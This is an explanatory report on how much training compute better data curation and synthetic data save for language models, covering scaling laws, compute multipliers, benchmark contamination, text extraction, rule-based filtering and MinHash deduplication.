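# How much training compute do better data and synthetic data save?

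## What does it mean to say that better data is worth more compute?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a large body of existing text, called a corpus. How good the model becomes depends on the corpus and on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model trained on well-chosen text needs less compute to reach a given level of ability than one trained on raw web pages. Researchers express this saving as a multiple of compute. A corpus is "worth 4× compute" if a model trained on it needs only a quarter of the compute to match a model trained on an ordinary corpus.

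### What training costs

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of making a language model. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A procedure called the optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. This is repeated for billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning, a later stage, continues the training on chosen examples of the behaviour the developer wants.

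A simple count gives the cost. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reasoned that each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. A model with N parameters therefore spends about 2N operations on a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs roughly twice as much again, or 4N. That makes 6N operations per token, and for a run over D tokens the training compute is

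C ≈ 6ND.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a public testbed in which researchers compete to build the best corpus, includes a mid-sized run that trains a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. That run takes about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ parameters) × (138 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3,700 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

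The formula ignores some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra work of relating each token to the ones before it, but this matters little in practice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations one by one for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals of 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate. A larger omission for this report is the compute used to prepare the corpus, because 6ND covers only the training run.

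Researchers measure the results of training by held-out loss or by benchmark scores. Held-out loss is the model's average prediction error on text that the developer kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better, and a loss of 2.18 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 percent. Benchmark scores come from tests with right and wrong answers. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Guessing earns 25 percent on it, and human experts score about 90 percent. Loss is convenient because it changes smoothly as training grows, but it depends on which text the developer held out. Studies that compare corpora therefore often use benchmarks, although they are noisier.

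### How loss falls as compute grows

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, tokens and compute increase. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because many sentences could continue in several ways. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

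The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published turned out to be slightly wrong, because their fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For the run from *DataComp-LM*, the formula gives penalties of about 0.18 each for model size and data, and a loss of 2.18. The constants were fitted to the corpus that Hoffmann and colleagues used, so this is an illustration and not a forecast for any other corpus. The table extends the calculation to runs with ten and a hundred times the compute, with 20 tokens per parameter throughout.

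| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 × 10²¹ | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 2.18 | 11% |
| 5.7 × 10²² | 22 billion | 436 billion | 2.05 | 13% |
| 5.7 × 10²³ | 69 billion | 1.38 trillion | 1.97 | 14% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor of 1.82. Loss therefore keeps falling as compute grows, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

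Under the refitted formula, the best split of a compute budget is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this ratio with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. A comparison of two corpora therefore has to get the split right for both, because a poor split for the baseline makes the other corpus look better than it is.

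Researchers still use and adjust the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the fitted constants hardly change under three ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters, while *Skaling* (2026) offers a variant with smaller prediction errors.

The formula has no term for data quality. D is only the number of tokens, so a token of spam counts as much as a token from a physics textbook. The effect of better text has to show up in the constants, and therefore each corpus has its own loss curve.

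### The compute multiplier

Suppose we train one series of models of increasing size on corpus A and another on corpus B. We plot each model's benchmark score against its training compute, on a horizontal axis where each step multiplies compute by ten, and draw a curve through each series. If B is the better corpus, its curve lies to the left of A's, because models trained on B reach every score with less compute.

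Suppose that models trained on corpus A reach a certain score at 10²¹ FLOP, and models trained on corpus B reach it at 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The compute multiplier of B relative to A is then 10²¹ / (2.5 × 10²⁰) = 4. On a plot of score against compute, with compute on a log scale, this ratio is the horizontal gap between the two curves at that score.

One could also report the vertical gap, the number of points that B adds at equal compute, but points on one test are not comparable with points on another. For this reason, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used compute as a common unit. They studied improvements that developers add after the initial training, but the arithmetic is the same for data. If a model has compute C and the improvement, C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the improvement would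 need to perform equally well. They call the ratio C′/C the compute-equivalent gain, which is another name for the compute multiplier. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with nearly everything, while a particular improvement may help with only one kind of task. The same warning applies to corpora.

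In the simplest case, a factor of 4 could arise because one token of corpus B lowers the loss as much as four tokens of corpus A. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call a token count adjusted in this way "effective data". If each token counts for k ordinary ones, kD replaces D in the loss formula. Reaching the same loss with ordinary tokens would take 6N × kD FLOP instead of 6ND, so the compute multiplier is exactly k. In the example, a model of 2.9 billion parameters trained on 58 billion tokens of corpus A uses about 10²¹ FLOP. The same model needs only 14.4 billion tokens of corpus B, and so a quarter of the compute. The best ratio drops from 20 tokens per parameter to 5. This fits a finding by Bi and colleagues, which Besiroglu and colleagues mention, that the best budget has fewer tokens per parameter when the data is of higher quality.

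With real corpora, a change in the data might alter how steeply the loss falls as compute grows. The two curves would then not be parallel, and the multiplier would depend on the amount of compute at which it is measured, a property called scale dependence. The clearest example so far comes from model design. Anson Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a compute multiplier of 6.3× over an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A multiplier is therefore incomplete without the compute at which it was measured.

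A given compute multiplier also lowers the loss less in a larger run. By the refitted formula, increasing compute from 2.5 × 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.14. The same fourfold increase from 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP lowers it by about 0.03. In a large run, a small difference in loss can therefore be worth several times the compute, and a small error in measuring the loss causes a large error in the multiplier.

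Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute multiplier, relative to a stated baseline. A run of 10²¹ FLOP on corpus B has an effective compute of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP relative to corpus A. If a better optimizer has a multiplier of 2, and the two gains do not overlap, effective compute is 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Forecasters use the same calculation over longer periods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grew roughly 10,000× from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models released four years apart, and assumes that better methods made each operation about 80 times as productive. On these figures, effective compute grew about 800,000×.

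AI companies also use these terms. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading developer regularly finds compute multipliers, mostly small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. He added that companies then spend the same or more on training and get a better model. "Saving compute" in this sense describes the size of an improvement and rarely means that a developer spends less.

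### What counts as data work

Most pretraining text begins as web pages, and developers can improve it in several steps. Extraction pulls the readable text out of a page's code, without the menus and advertisements. Rule-based filters remove documents that fail simple tests, such as those for spam or the wrong language. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. A small model called a quality classifier scores each document so that the developer can keep only the best. Mixing sets the shares of different sources, such as web pages, code and encyclopedias. Ordering sets which text the model is trained on early and which late. Together, these steps are called data curation. Developers can also use synthetic data, which is text that another model has written, either from scratch or by rephrasing existing documents.

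Everything else about pretraining is the model recipe: the architecture, the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters, and the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment. A compute multiplier for data makes sense only if the recipe stays fixed while the corpus changes. Li and colleagues built their testbed around this rule because earlier studies had often compared corpora using models that also differed in design or compute, so nobody could tell which difference had produced the result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both, training combinations of recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025 to measure how much of the progress came from each.

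### Why the size of the saving matters

Forecasts of AI usually treat progress as the product of more hardware and better methods, and they count better data among the methods. When Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, they called the trend algorithmic progress, although they listed better data among its causes. Ho now thinks that most of it may have come from data, and that the name is probably a misnomer. Whether progress comes from data or algorithms matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes as a period of rapid progress "due to AI improving AI algorithms and data", without any need for more chips. Data might be easier to improve than algorithms, because Ho suggests that a shortage of training compute may hold back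 data work less than the search for new model designs. But the gains from data might also run out, since most of the corpora that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better selection can gain from a fixed collection. How fast AI could improve on existing hardware therefore depends partly on how large the data multipliers are, whether they hold in the biggest models, and how much research it takes to find the next one.

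## How is the saving measured, and why do the figures disagree?

Published multipliers for better data range from less than 2× to more than 10×. Some of that spread comes from differences between the corpora, and much of it comes from how researchers measure the saving. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) compared one filtered corpus with its unfiltered source and found a multiplier of 10.4× on one benchmark and 1.8× on another.

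### The corpus swap

The standard experiment changes the corpus but keeps the model recipe and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) fixed. Researchers train models on each corpus at several compute budgets, trying different splits between parameters and tokens to find the best one for each corpus. They then plot benchmark score against compute for each corpus and calculate the multiplier by comparing how much compute each one needs to reach a target score.

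Mizrahi and colleagues trained 53 models per corpus, with training compute from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They fitted the curves in two steps. One formula predicts a model's loss on a benchmark's text from its parameter count and number of training tokens, and a second converts that loss into a percentage of correct answers. Predicting loss first is useful because small models often do no better than guessing. On most of the corpora, a model needed about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens to beat chance on MMLU.

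Fixing the recipe does not make the comparison perfectly fair. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) presents reference models trained on several corpora with the same settings, which its developers chose in trial runs on two of the corpora, C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Those settings may suit these two better than the rest. But if researchers tuned the settings separately for each corpus, they might search harder for good settings on some than on others. A multiplier of 1.1× or 1.2× could easily come from tuning.

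Many developers only want to know which corpus is best, and a simpler experiment can tell them that. *DataDecide* (2025) measures how often the better of two corpora in small runs is also better when the models have a billion parameters. This ranks the corpora but doesn't estimate how much compute the better one saves.

### One new corpus, three multipliers

Suppose a team has built a new corpus and wants to compare it with an ordinary filtered one. The invented figures below show how much training compute, in FLOP, models need to reach each of two scores. Raw web pages are a second, weaker baseline.

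| Target score | New corpus | Filtered corpus | Raw web pages | Multiplier over filtered | Multiplier over raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2× | 5× |
| 50% | 1 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²² | 5× | 10× |

The team could truthfully report a saving of 2×, 5× or 10×. The saving over the filtered corpus rises from 2× to 5× because the new corpus has the steeper curve, and changing the baseline to raw pages doubles the 5× to 10×.

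The target matters this much in real experiments too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the Transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, as a multiplier of 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one.

Interpreting a gain in benchmark points requires the same curves. If the curves in the example are straight lines on a log scale, then at 10²¹ FLOP the new corpus scores 50 percent and the filtered one 45 percent. The filtered corpus needs 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach 50 percent, so the five-point gain is equivalent to a compute saving of 5×. But the new corpus reaches 45 percent at about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so measured at that score the saving is 3.2×. Davidson and colleagues define the gain in the first way, while Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, calculate it in the second. The two methods give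 the same figure when the curves are parallel.

Converting a gain in benchmark score into a compute saving requires a curve that shows how the score rises with compute. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex trained versions of a large model on 2 trillion tokens each, and a new data mixture raised the average benchmark score from 63.0 to 67.0. If that average normally rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the gain is worth about 2.5× in compute. If it rises by only 4 points, the gain is worth about 10×. Yandex reports the gain only in points, so readers cannot work out how much compute the mixture saved.

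*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) shows how to convert a gain in benchmark score into a compute saving. The researchers let five models look up documents from their training data while answering questions. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to MMLU score for the same models without lookup, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without lookup would need to match each model with it. The average multiplier was 4.86×, but for the largest model it was 2.88×. The gain came from lookup rather than a better corpus, but the calculation would be the same for both.

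Converting a score into a compute multiplier magnifies small errors, as converting loss does. In the invented example, the filtered corpus's score rises by about 7 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so a one-point error changes the multiplier by almost 40 percent.

### Loss or benchmark scores?

Researchers can compare two optimizers by held-out loss, because both models train on the same text. When the corpora differ, the loss on each one's own held-out text doesn't show which corpus is better. A corpus of near-identical product listings would give a very low loss, since the next word is easy to guess, but a model trained on it would answer few questions correctly.

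Models trained on different corpora can be compared by their loss on one common text, but the result depends on the text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models trained on C4 and on another web-based corpus, RedPajama, using CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models looked better on CoQA when models were matched by their loss on C4, but the C4 models looked better when they were matched by their loss on program code. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports more generally that the pretraining corpus substantially affects how loss on one text relates to loss on test questions. A common text tends to favour whichever corpus resembles it, and models with equal loss on it can differ in ability.

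Loss can also miss part of a gain. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, repeated up to 100 times, and then tried adding English text. Adding English helped as much as having 2 to 3 times as much Arabic data when measured by loss on Arabic web pages, and 2 to 13 times as much when measured by accuracy on science questions in Arabic. These are multiples of data, not of compute. They think the English text taught the models facts that were missing from the small Arabic corpus, and that loss on more Arabic web text hardly reflects this. The figure of 13 is uncertain because models trained on Arabic alone scored around 30 percent, while guessing would score 25, and a difference of a few points that close to chance can produce a large multiple.

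For these reasons, most corpus comparisons use benchmarks, but the measured saving then depends on the choice of benchmarks. The table gives more of the multipliers that Mizrahi and colleagues measured for their filtered corpus.

| Benchmark | Kind of question | Multiplier over unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.4× |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 9.5× |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 5.2× |
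| WebQuestions | Facts about people and places | 2.8× |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.8× |

The multiplier across all ten of their benchmarks was 4.7×. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that filtering helps most where the relevant knowledge sits in particular documents, which a filter can find. It should help less on pronoun tests, because nearly any text gives practice with pronouns. An average over benchmarks therefore depends on how many science quizzes it includes, and Patel and Han expect that coding tests would have given them very different multipliers. Some benchmarks do not yield usable curves. Lourie and colleagues found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study.

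### Better scores without better prediction

Loss and benchmarks disagree most sharply in a study of quality classifiers by Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (first posted as *The Data-Quality Illusion*). Developers usually train such a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages. The common explanation for why filtering with it works is that the pages it keeps resemble the good documents.

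To test it, Nait Saada and colleagues took RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and built classifiers from several sets of good documents, including OpenOrca (worked answers written by language models) and KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web text). They trained models with 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens each, keeping a smaller fraction of the top-ranked web pages each time. Even the smallest fraction had enough text to avoid repetition.

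As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose, while loss on the good documents fell and then rose again. When the good documents came from OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, the models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted them worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. For these models, a multiplier would be above 1 if calculated from ARC-Easy and below 1 if calculated from loss on KnowledgePile.

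The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. For a document x, an ideal classifier gives the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) is the probability of finding the document among the good ones and p_web(x) the probability of finding it among ordinary web pages. A high score requires a document to be typical of the good set and also rare on the web. Good documents that look like ordinary pages get low scores, and the filter throws out web pages similar to them. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top group and sharply raised it on the bottom group. The top groups were also the most similar to the benchmark questions.

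They also tested whether training on the good text itself, if there were enough of it, would work better than training on text selected to resemble it. They used the OpenOrca classifier to select the top 20 percent of web pages and treated this large selection as the good set. They then trained a second classifier on it and kept only the top 1 percent. A model trained on the good set reached 50.1 percent accuracy, while one trained on the second selection reached 53.8 percent. If resemblance to the good set determined accuracy, the first model should have scored higher.

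Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that classifiers help mainly by removing bad text. Their models were small and most of the accuracy figures come from ARC-Easy, so the result might differ for a large model on a broad set of tests. They also found that one classifier had partly learned to recognise length. OpenOrca's documents are short, and the classifier gave short web pages high scores. The study is a good reason to distrust a compute multiplier that rests on a single benchmark or held-out text.

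### Weak baselines and unequal comparisons

Mizrahi and colleagues measured their filter against more than one baseline. On one collection of web pages, it had a multiplier of 4.7× over no filtering but only 1.8× over DCLM-Baseline, the filtered corpus that Li and colleagues built with their testbed, so the older filter already provided about 2.6× (4.7 / 1.8). Someone studying total progress in data quality might reasonably use the larger figure, but a developer who already uses DCLM-Baseline would gain 1.8× from switching.

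Weak baselines distort estimates more when someone multiplies results from different papers. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements to model design separately, and the product of the multipliers was 21.7×. When they applied the improvements together, the multiplier was 7.9×. The savings from two filters that remove the same spam would overlap in the same way.

Researchers also differ in what they hold equal. Two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens use equal compute, because compute depends on those two numbers (C ≈ 6ND), and the result is a difference in points. But a small corpus runs out. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a study of generated text, therefore has the baseline model repeat the original corpus 20 times, so that it trains on as many tokens as the model with the extra text. A baseline that stopped after one pass would have used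 far less compute, and the generated text would have looked better than it was. Mizrahi and colleagues calculated their multipliers as if text were unlimited, but the top tenth of one of their collections holds only 630 billion tokens, and developers now commonly train on more than 15 trillion.

The least reliable comparisons use finished models from different developers. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an internet forum, derives a multiplier of more than 10× on the HellaSwag benchmark from three model families, Gopher, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Each family has its own training recipe, and Gopher also uses a different corpus from the other two, so the multiplier does not isolate the effect of better data. Li and colleagues' comparison of their own model with Meta's Llama 3 has the same weakness.

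### The cost of preparing the text

Most multipliers leave out the compute used to build the corpus. For filtering, the omission is sometimes harmless. A classifier with 302 million parameters that reads ten tokens for every one it keeps would use about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP per kept token, at 2 operations per parameter per token read. Training a model of 6.9 billion parameters on that token takes about 41 × 10⁹ FLOP, so filtering adds about 15 percent. Mizrahi and colleagues found that a classifier of this size selected data no better than FastText, a far simpler program that takes almost no compute to run.

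Generating synthetic text can take more compute than the training run. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to paraphrase documents, and some of the models it trained had only 370 million parameters. At those sizes, generating a token takes about 3.4 × 10⁹ FLOP, and training on it once takes 2.2 × 10⁹. The researchers left generation out of training compute because it can happen separately from training. That is reasonable if many later models will use the same text, since the generation compute per model is then small. For a single small model, counting it could eliminate the saving.

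### Test questions in the training text

Benchmark questions and answers circulate on the web, and a model may have trained on them. Quality filters can make this contamination worse. The team behind *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, mixed 35 benchmark questions with their answers into almost 100,000 web documents and ran several classifiers on them. The classifier that Li and colleagues had used for DCLM-Baseline placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5 percent. If a developer keeps only that top 5 percent, any leaked question becomes about 20 times as common in the training text. The Gaperon team suspects that the classifier scores this format highly because it was trained on short questions with direct answers.

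They also searched the training data of two generations of OLMo, an open model. They found 1 percent of MMLU's questions in the first generation's data and 24 percent in the second's, for which the developers had used this classifier. Some matches are false positives, such as the stock phrase "Which of the following statements is true?" Models from other developers also did better on the matched questions, so those questions may be easier.

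Leakage can raise scores. When the Gaperon team deliberately put test questions into the last stage of training, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 52 to 65 percent on MMLU. But this took heavy exposure, and the evidence that accidental leaks explain the gains from filtering is weak. When Mizrahi and colleagues removed documents that overlapped with their tests, the average score fell only from 62.5 to 62.3. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a filter still beat random selection after the researchers removed the overlap from both the training text and the tests. These checks look for shared runs of words, so they would miss reworded questions.

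A corpus can be selected to favour a test without containing any of its questions. Mizrahi and colleagues did this openly with a filter that ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from chosen benchmarks. They aimed one version at ten common benchmarks and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. It averaged 66.5 percent on those ten, against 64.8 percent for DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks it averaged 44.2 percent, against 46.3 percent for DCLM-Baseline. Whether the new corpus saves or wastes compute therefore depends on which benchmarks are used.

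Ordinary filters also have some of this bias, because researchers try different versions and keep the one that scores best. Li and colleagues picked the examples for their classifier that way. The fairest test uses benchmarks that weren't used to choose the data. When Mizrahi and colleagues targeted their filter at the 39 other benchmarks and tested on the original ten, the model scored 65.0 percent, and its lead over DCLM-Baseline shrank from 1.7 points to 0.2.

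## How much compute do cleaning, deduplication and quality filtering save?

Most public training corpora begin as web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has saved copies of the web since 2007. Its April 2024 crawl holds 2.7 billion pages, according to Hugging Face, a company that publishes models and datasets. Developers discard most of this text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that only 2.1 percent of the tokens in a random sample of Common Crawl remained after applying the filters used for one popular corpus. The compute savings vary widely between steps, and one of the largest seems to come from extracting the text from the web pages.

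### The DataComp-LM experiments

The best public evidence on the separate steps is still DataComp-LM (DCLM), a testbed that Li and colleagues released in 2024. Newer corpora have surpassed theirs, but researchers still use their setup. For example, *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), which studies choosing pages by their place in the web's network of links, runs all its experiments on DCLM.

Li and colleagues gathered 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents, covering Common Crawl up to the end of 2022. They left out later pages to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. Experiments come in five sizes, from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. Each size has a fixed pool of documents and model recipe, so only the filtering changes. They ran 416 baseline experiments. Corpora ranked in much the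 same order at small and large sizes, so they could test many data-processing steps on small models.

The full test suite has 53 benchmarks. Most comparisons use a "core" score, the average of 22 benchmarks that give steady results even for small models. The score is rescaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means every answer is right.

These experiments measure gains in points rather than compute, but two of the runs allow a rough conversion. Models trained on the final DCLM corpus scored 31.1 at 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 44.1 at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 9.5 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a one-point gain corresponds to a compute saving of roughly 1.3×. The conversions below are estimates, because a curve based on two runs is very crude.

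### Getting the text out of the page

A web page's HTML is the code a browser uses to display it. On a page with a bread recipe, the HTML contains the recipe along with a menu, a cookie notice, advertisements and links to other recipes. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of every page, but much of this clutter is still in it. Two free programs, trafilatura and resiliparse, try to extract only the main text from the HTML.

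Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on text from each extraction method, applying the same filters afterwards. The core score was 20.7 with Common Crawl's own text, 24.1 with resiliparse and 24.5 with trafilatura. They describe the gain as at least 2.5 points. By the rough conversion, a gain of 2.5 points is equivalent to using about 1.8× as much compute, and the 3.4 points from resiliparse to about 2.3×. They chose resiliparse for the whole pool because it is eight times faster than trafilatura. Several older corpora, including C4 and RedPajama, use Common Crawl's own text, which may partly explain why they did worse in these tests.

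Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) also found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that models did clearly better when trained on text extracted with trafilatura than on Common Crawl's ready-made text. They built the 15-trillion-token FineWeb corpus from 96 crawls.

The free programs often damage or drop formulas and code, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a large open-weight model called Beam. The company wrote its own extractor to keep the formulas and code.

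### Rules for language and repetition

Next, a small program estimates how likely a page's text is to be English, and Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.65 out of 1. Other simple rules reject pages that are mostly repeated lines or phrases, or that contain hardly any common words such as "the" and "with".

In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, the English rule alone left 28 percent of the tokens, the repetition rule alone left 45 percent, and the common-words rule alone left 50 percent. Those three and some similar rules together left 13 percent.

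Developers used to choose such rules mostly by reading samples of pages. Penedo and colleagues worked more systematically. They took a better and a worse version of the same old crawl, computed more than 50 statistics for the documents in each, and looked for values that were more common in the worse version. This gave them 16 candidate rules. They trained models to test every one and kept the three that helped most, which reject a page if

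- no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10 percent of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together the three rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent. An older rule from C4, which deletes every line that does not end in punctuation, improved one benchmark more than any other single C4 rule did. But it removed about 30 percent of the tokens, and Penedo and colleagues left it out.

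Such rules can reject good pages. The bread recipe could fail two of the three tests, because a list of ingredients is a series of short lines without full stops. The problem is larger for mathematics and code. Reflection AI applied a widely used set of rules to the technical web pages it had selected for Beam and found that the rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens, about 1.8 trillion in all. Reflection AI therefore sorts pages by subject first and uses different rules for each subject.

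No experiment in DCLM isolates the compute saved by rules. The nearest evidence is a comparison of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on four older corpora. RefinedWeb, which relies on extraction, rules and deduplication, had a core score of 36.9, while C4, Dolma and RedPajama scored between 34.2 and 35.3. But RefinedWeb also has better text extraction than the other three, so some of its lead comes from that.

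### Finding near-copies

A popular recipe turns up on dozens of other sites. Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns any text into a number and always gives identical texts the same number. A program can then delete every page whose number matches an earlier page's. This step alone cut Reflection AI's collection from 245 billion pages to 97 billion.

The harder cases are pages that differ by a date, a site name or a few words. The usual method for these is MinHash. Take two very short documents:

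- A: "the shop sells fresh bread every morning"
- B: "the shop sells fresh bread every evening"

The program first breaks each document into overlapping runs of words. With three-word runs, each document has five runs, and four of them appear in both documents. There are six different runs, so the similarity of the documents is 4/6, or 0.67. Next, a hash function gives each run an arbitrary number, and the program records only the smallest number in each document. The table shows two invented hash functions.

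| Run of words | Found in | First hash | Second hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shop sells | A and B | 71 | 40 |
| shop sells fresh | A and B | 12 | 83 |
| sells fresh bread | A and B | 55 | 29 |
| fresh bread every | A and B | 38 | 66 |
| bread every morning | A | 90 | 17 |
| bread every evening | B | 44 | 52 |

The smallest number under the first hash is 12 in both documents, which is a match, but under the second it is 17 in A and 29 in B. The smallest numbers match whenever the lowest-numbered of the six runs is one that the documents share. Each of the six is equally likely to be lowest, so the chance of a match is 4/6, which equals the similarity. A few dozen of these smallest numbers can therefore replace the full text when comparing documents of any length.

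Comparing every pair of documents would still take far too long. Penedo and colleagues used runs of five words and 112 hash functions, which they divided into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as copies if all 8 numbers match in at least one group. If the similarity is s, the chance of a match in a given group is s⁸, so the chance that the program catches the pair is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Hugging Face puts the chance that two documents match at 56 percent for a similarity of 0.7, 77 percent for 0.75, 92 percent for 0.8 and 98.8 percent for 0.85. At 0.5 the chance is about 5 percent. The program can find the matches by sorting documents by their group numbers, without comparing pairs. It then keeps one document from each cluster of copies.

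A Bloom filter is another way to find repeated text. It consists of a long row of bits, all 0 at the start, and a few hash functions that turn a run of words into positions in the row. Suppose the row has ten bits and "fresh bread every" gives positions 2 and 7. The program sets both bits to 1. The next run, "bread every morning", gives positions 4 and 7. Bit 4 is still 0, so this run is certainly new, and the program sets that bit too. If "fresh bread every" comes up again, bits 2 and 7 are both 1, so the run has probably appeared before. A new run that happened to give positions 2 and 4 would be mistaken for a repeat, but a real filter has so many bits that this is rare. To catch near-copies, a program can check all the runs in a passage and delete the passage if most of them are already in the filter.

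Li and colleagues compared the two methods with their largest standard run, and the core scores differed by no more than 0.2 points. They used the Bloom filter for their final corpus because it works better on collections of more than 10 terabytes.

It is less clear how much compute deduplication saves compared with leaving the copies in. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 crawls at once, they cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on text with all its copies. They then looked at a crawl from 2013 that had lost about 90 percent of its text. A model trained on the deleted text did better than one trained on the remaining text, which had more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so deleting every repeat from the old crawls leaves mostly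 pages that did not stay online.

Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better models, about as good as those trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from deleting clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that deleting small clusters makes models worse.

Small experiments also underestimate how much compute deduplication saves in longer training runs. Hugging Face simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appears 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, nearly every document appears only once, so the duplication would barely affect a small model trained on that sample. In a sample of 1 trillion tokens, most documents appear several times.

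Two methods from 2023 go further and remove pages with similar meaning. SemDeDup turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, groups documents with similar lists, and removes those that are too close to another in their group. D4 does the same, then removes the most typical documents. When Li and colleagues tried SemDeDup in place of a quality classifier, the core score was 27.1, slightly below the 27.5 they got without SemDeDup.

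### Choosing the best pages

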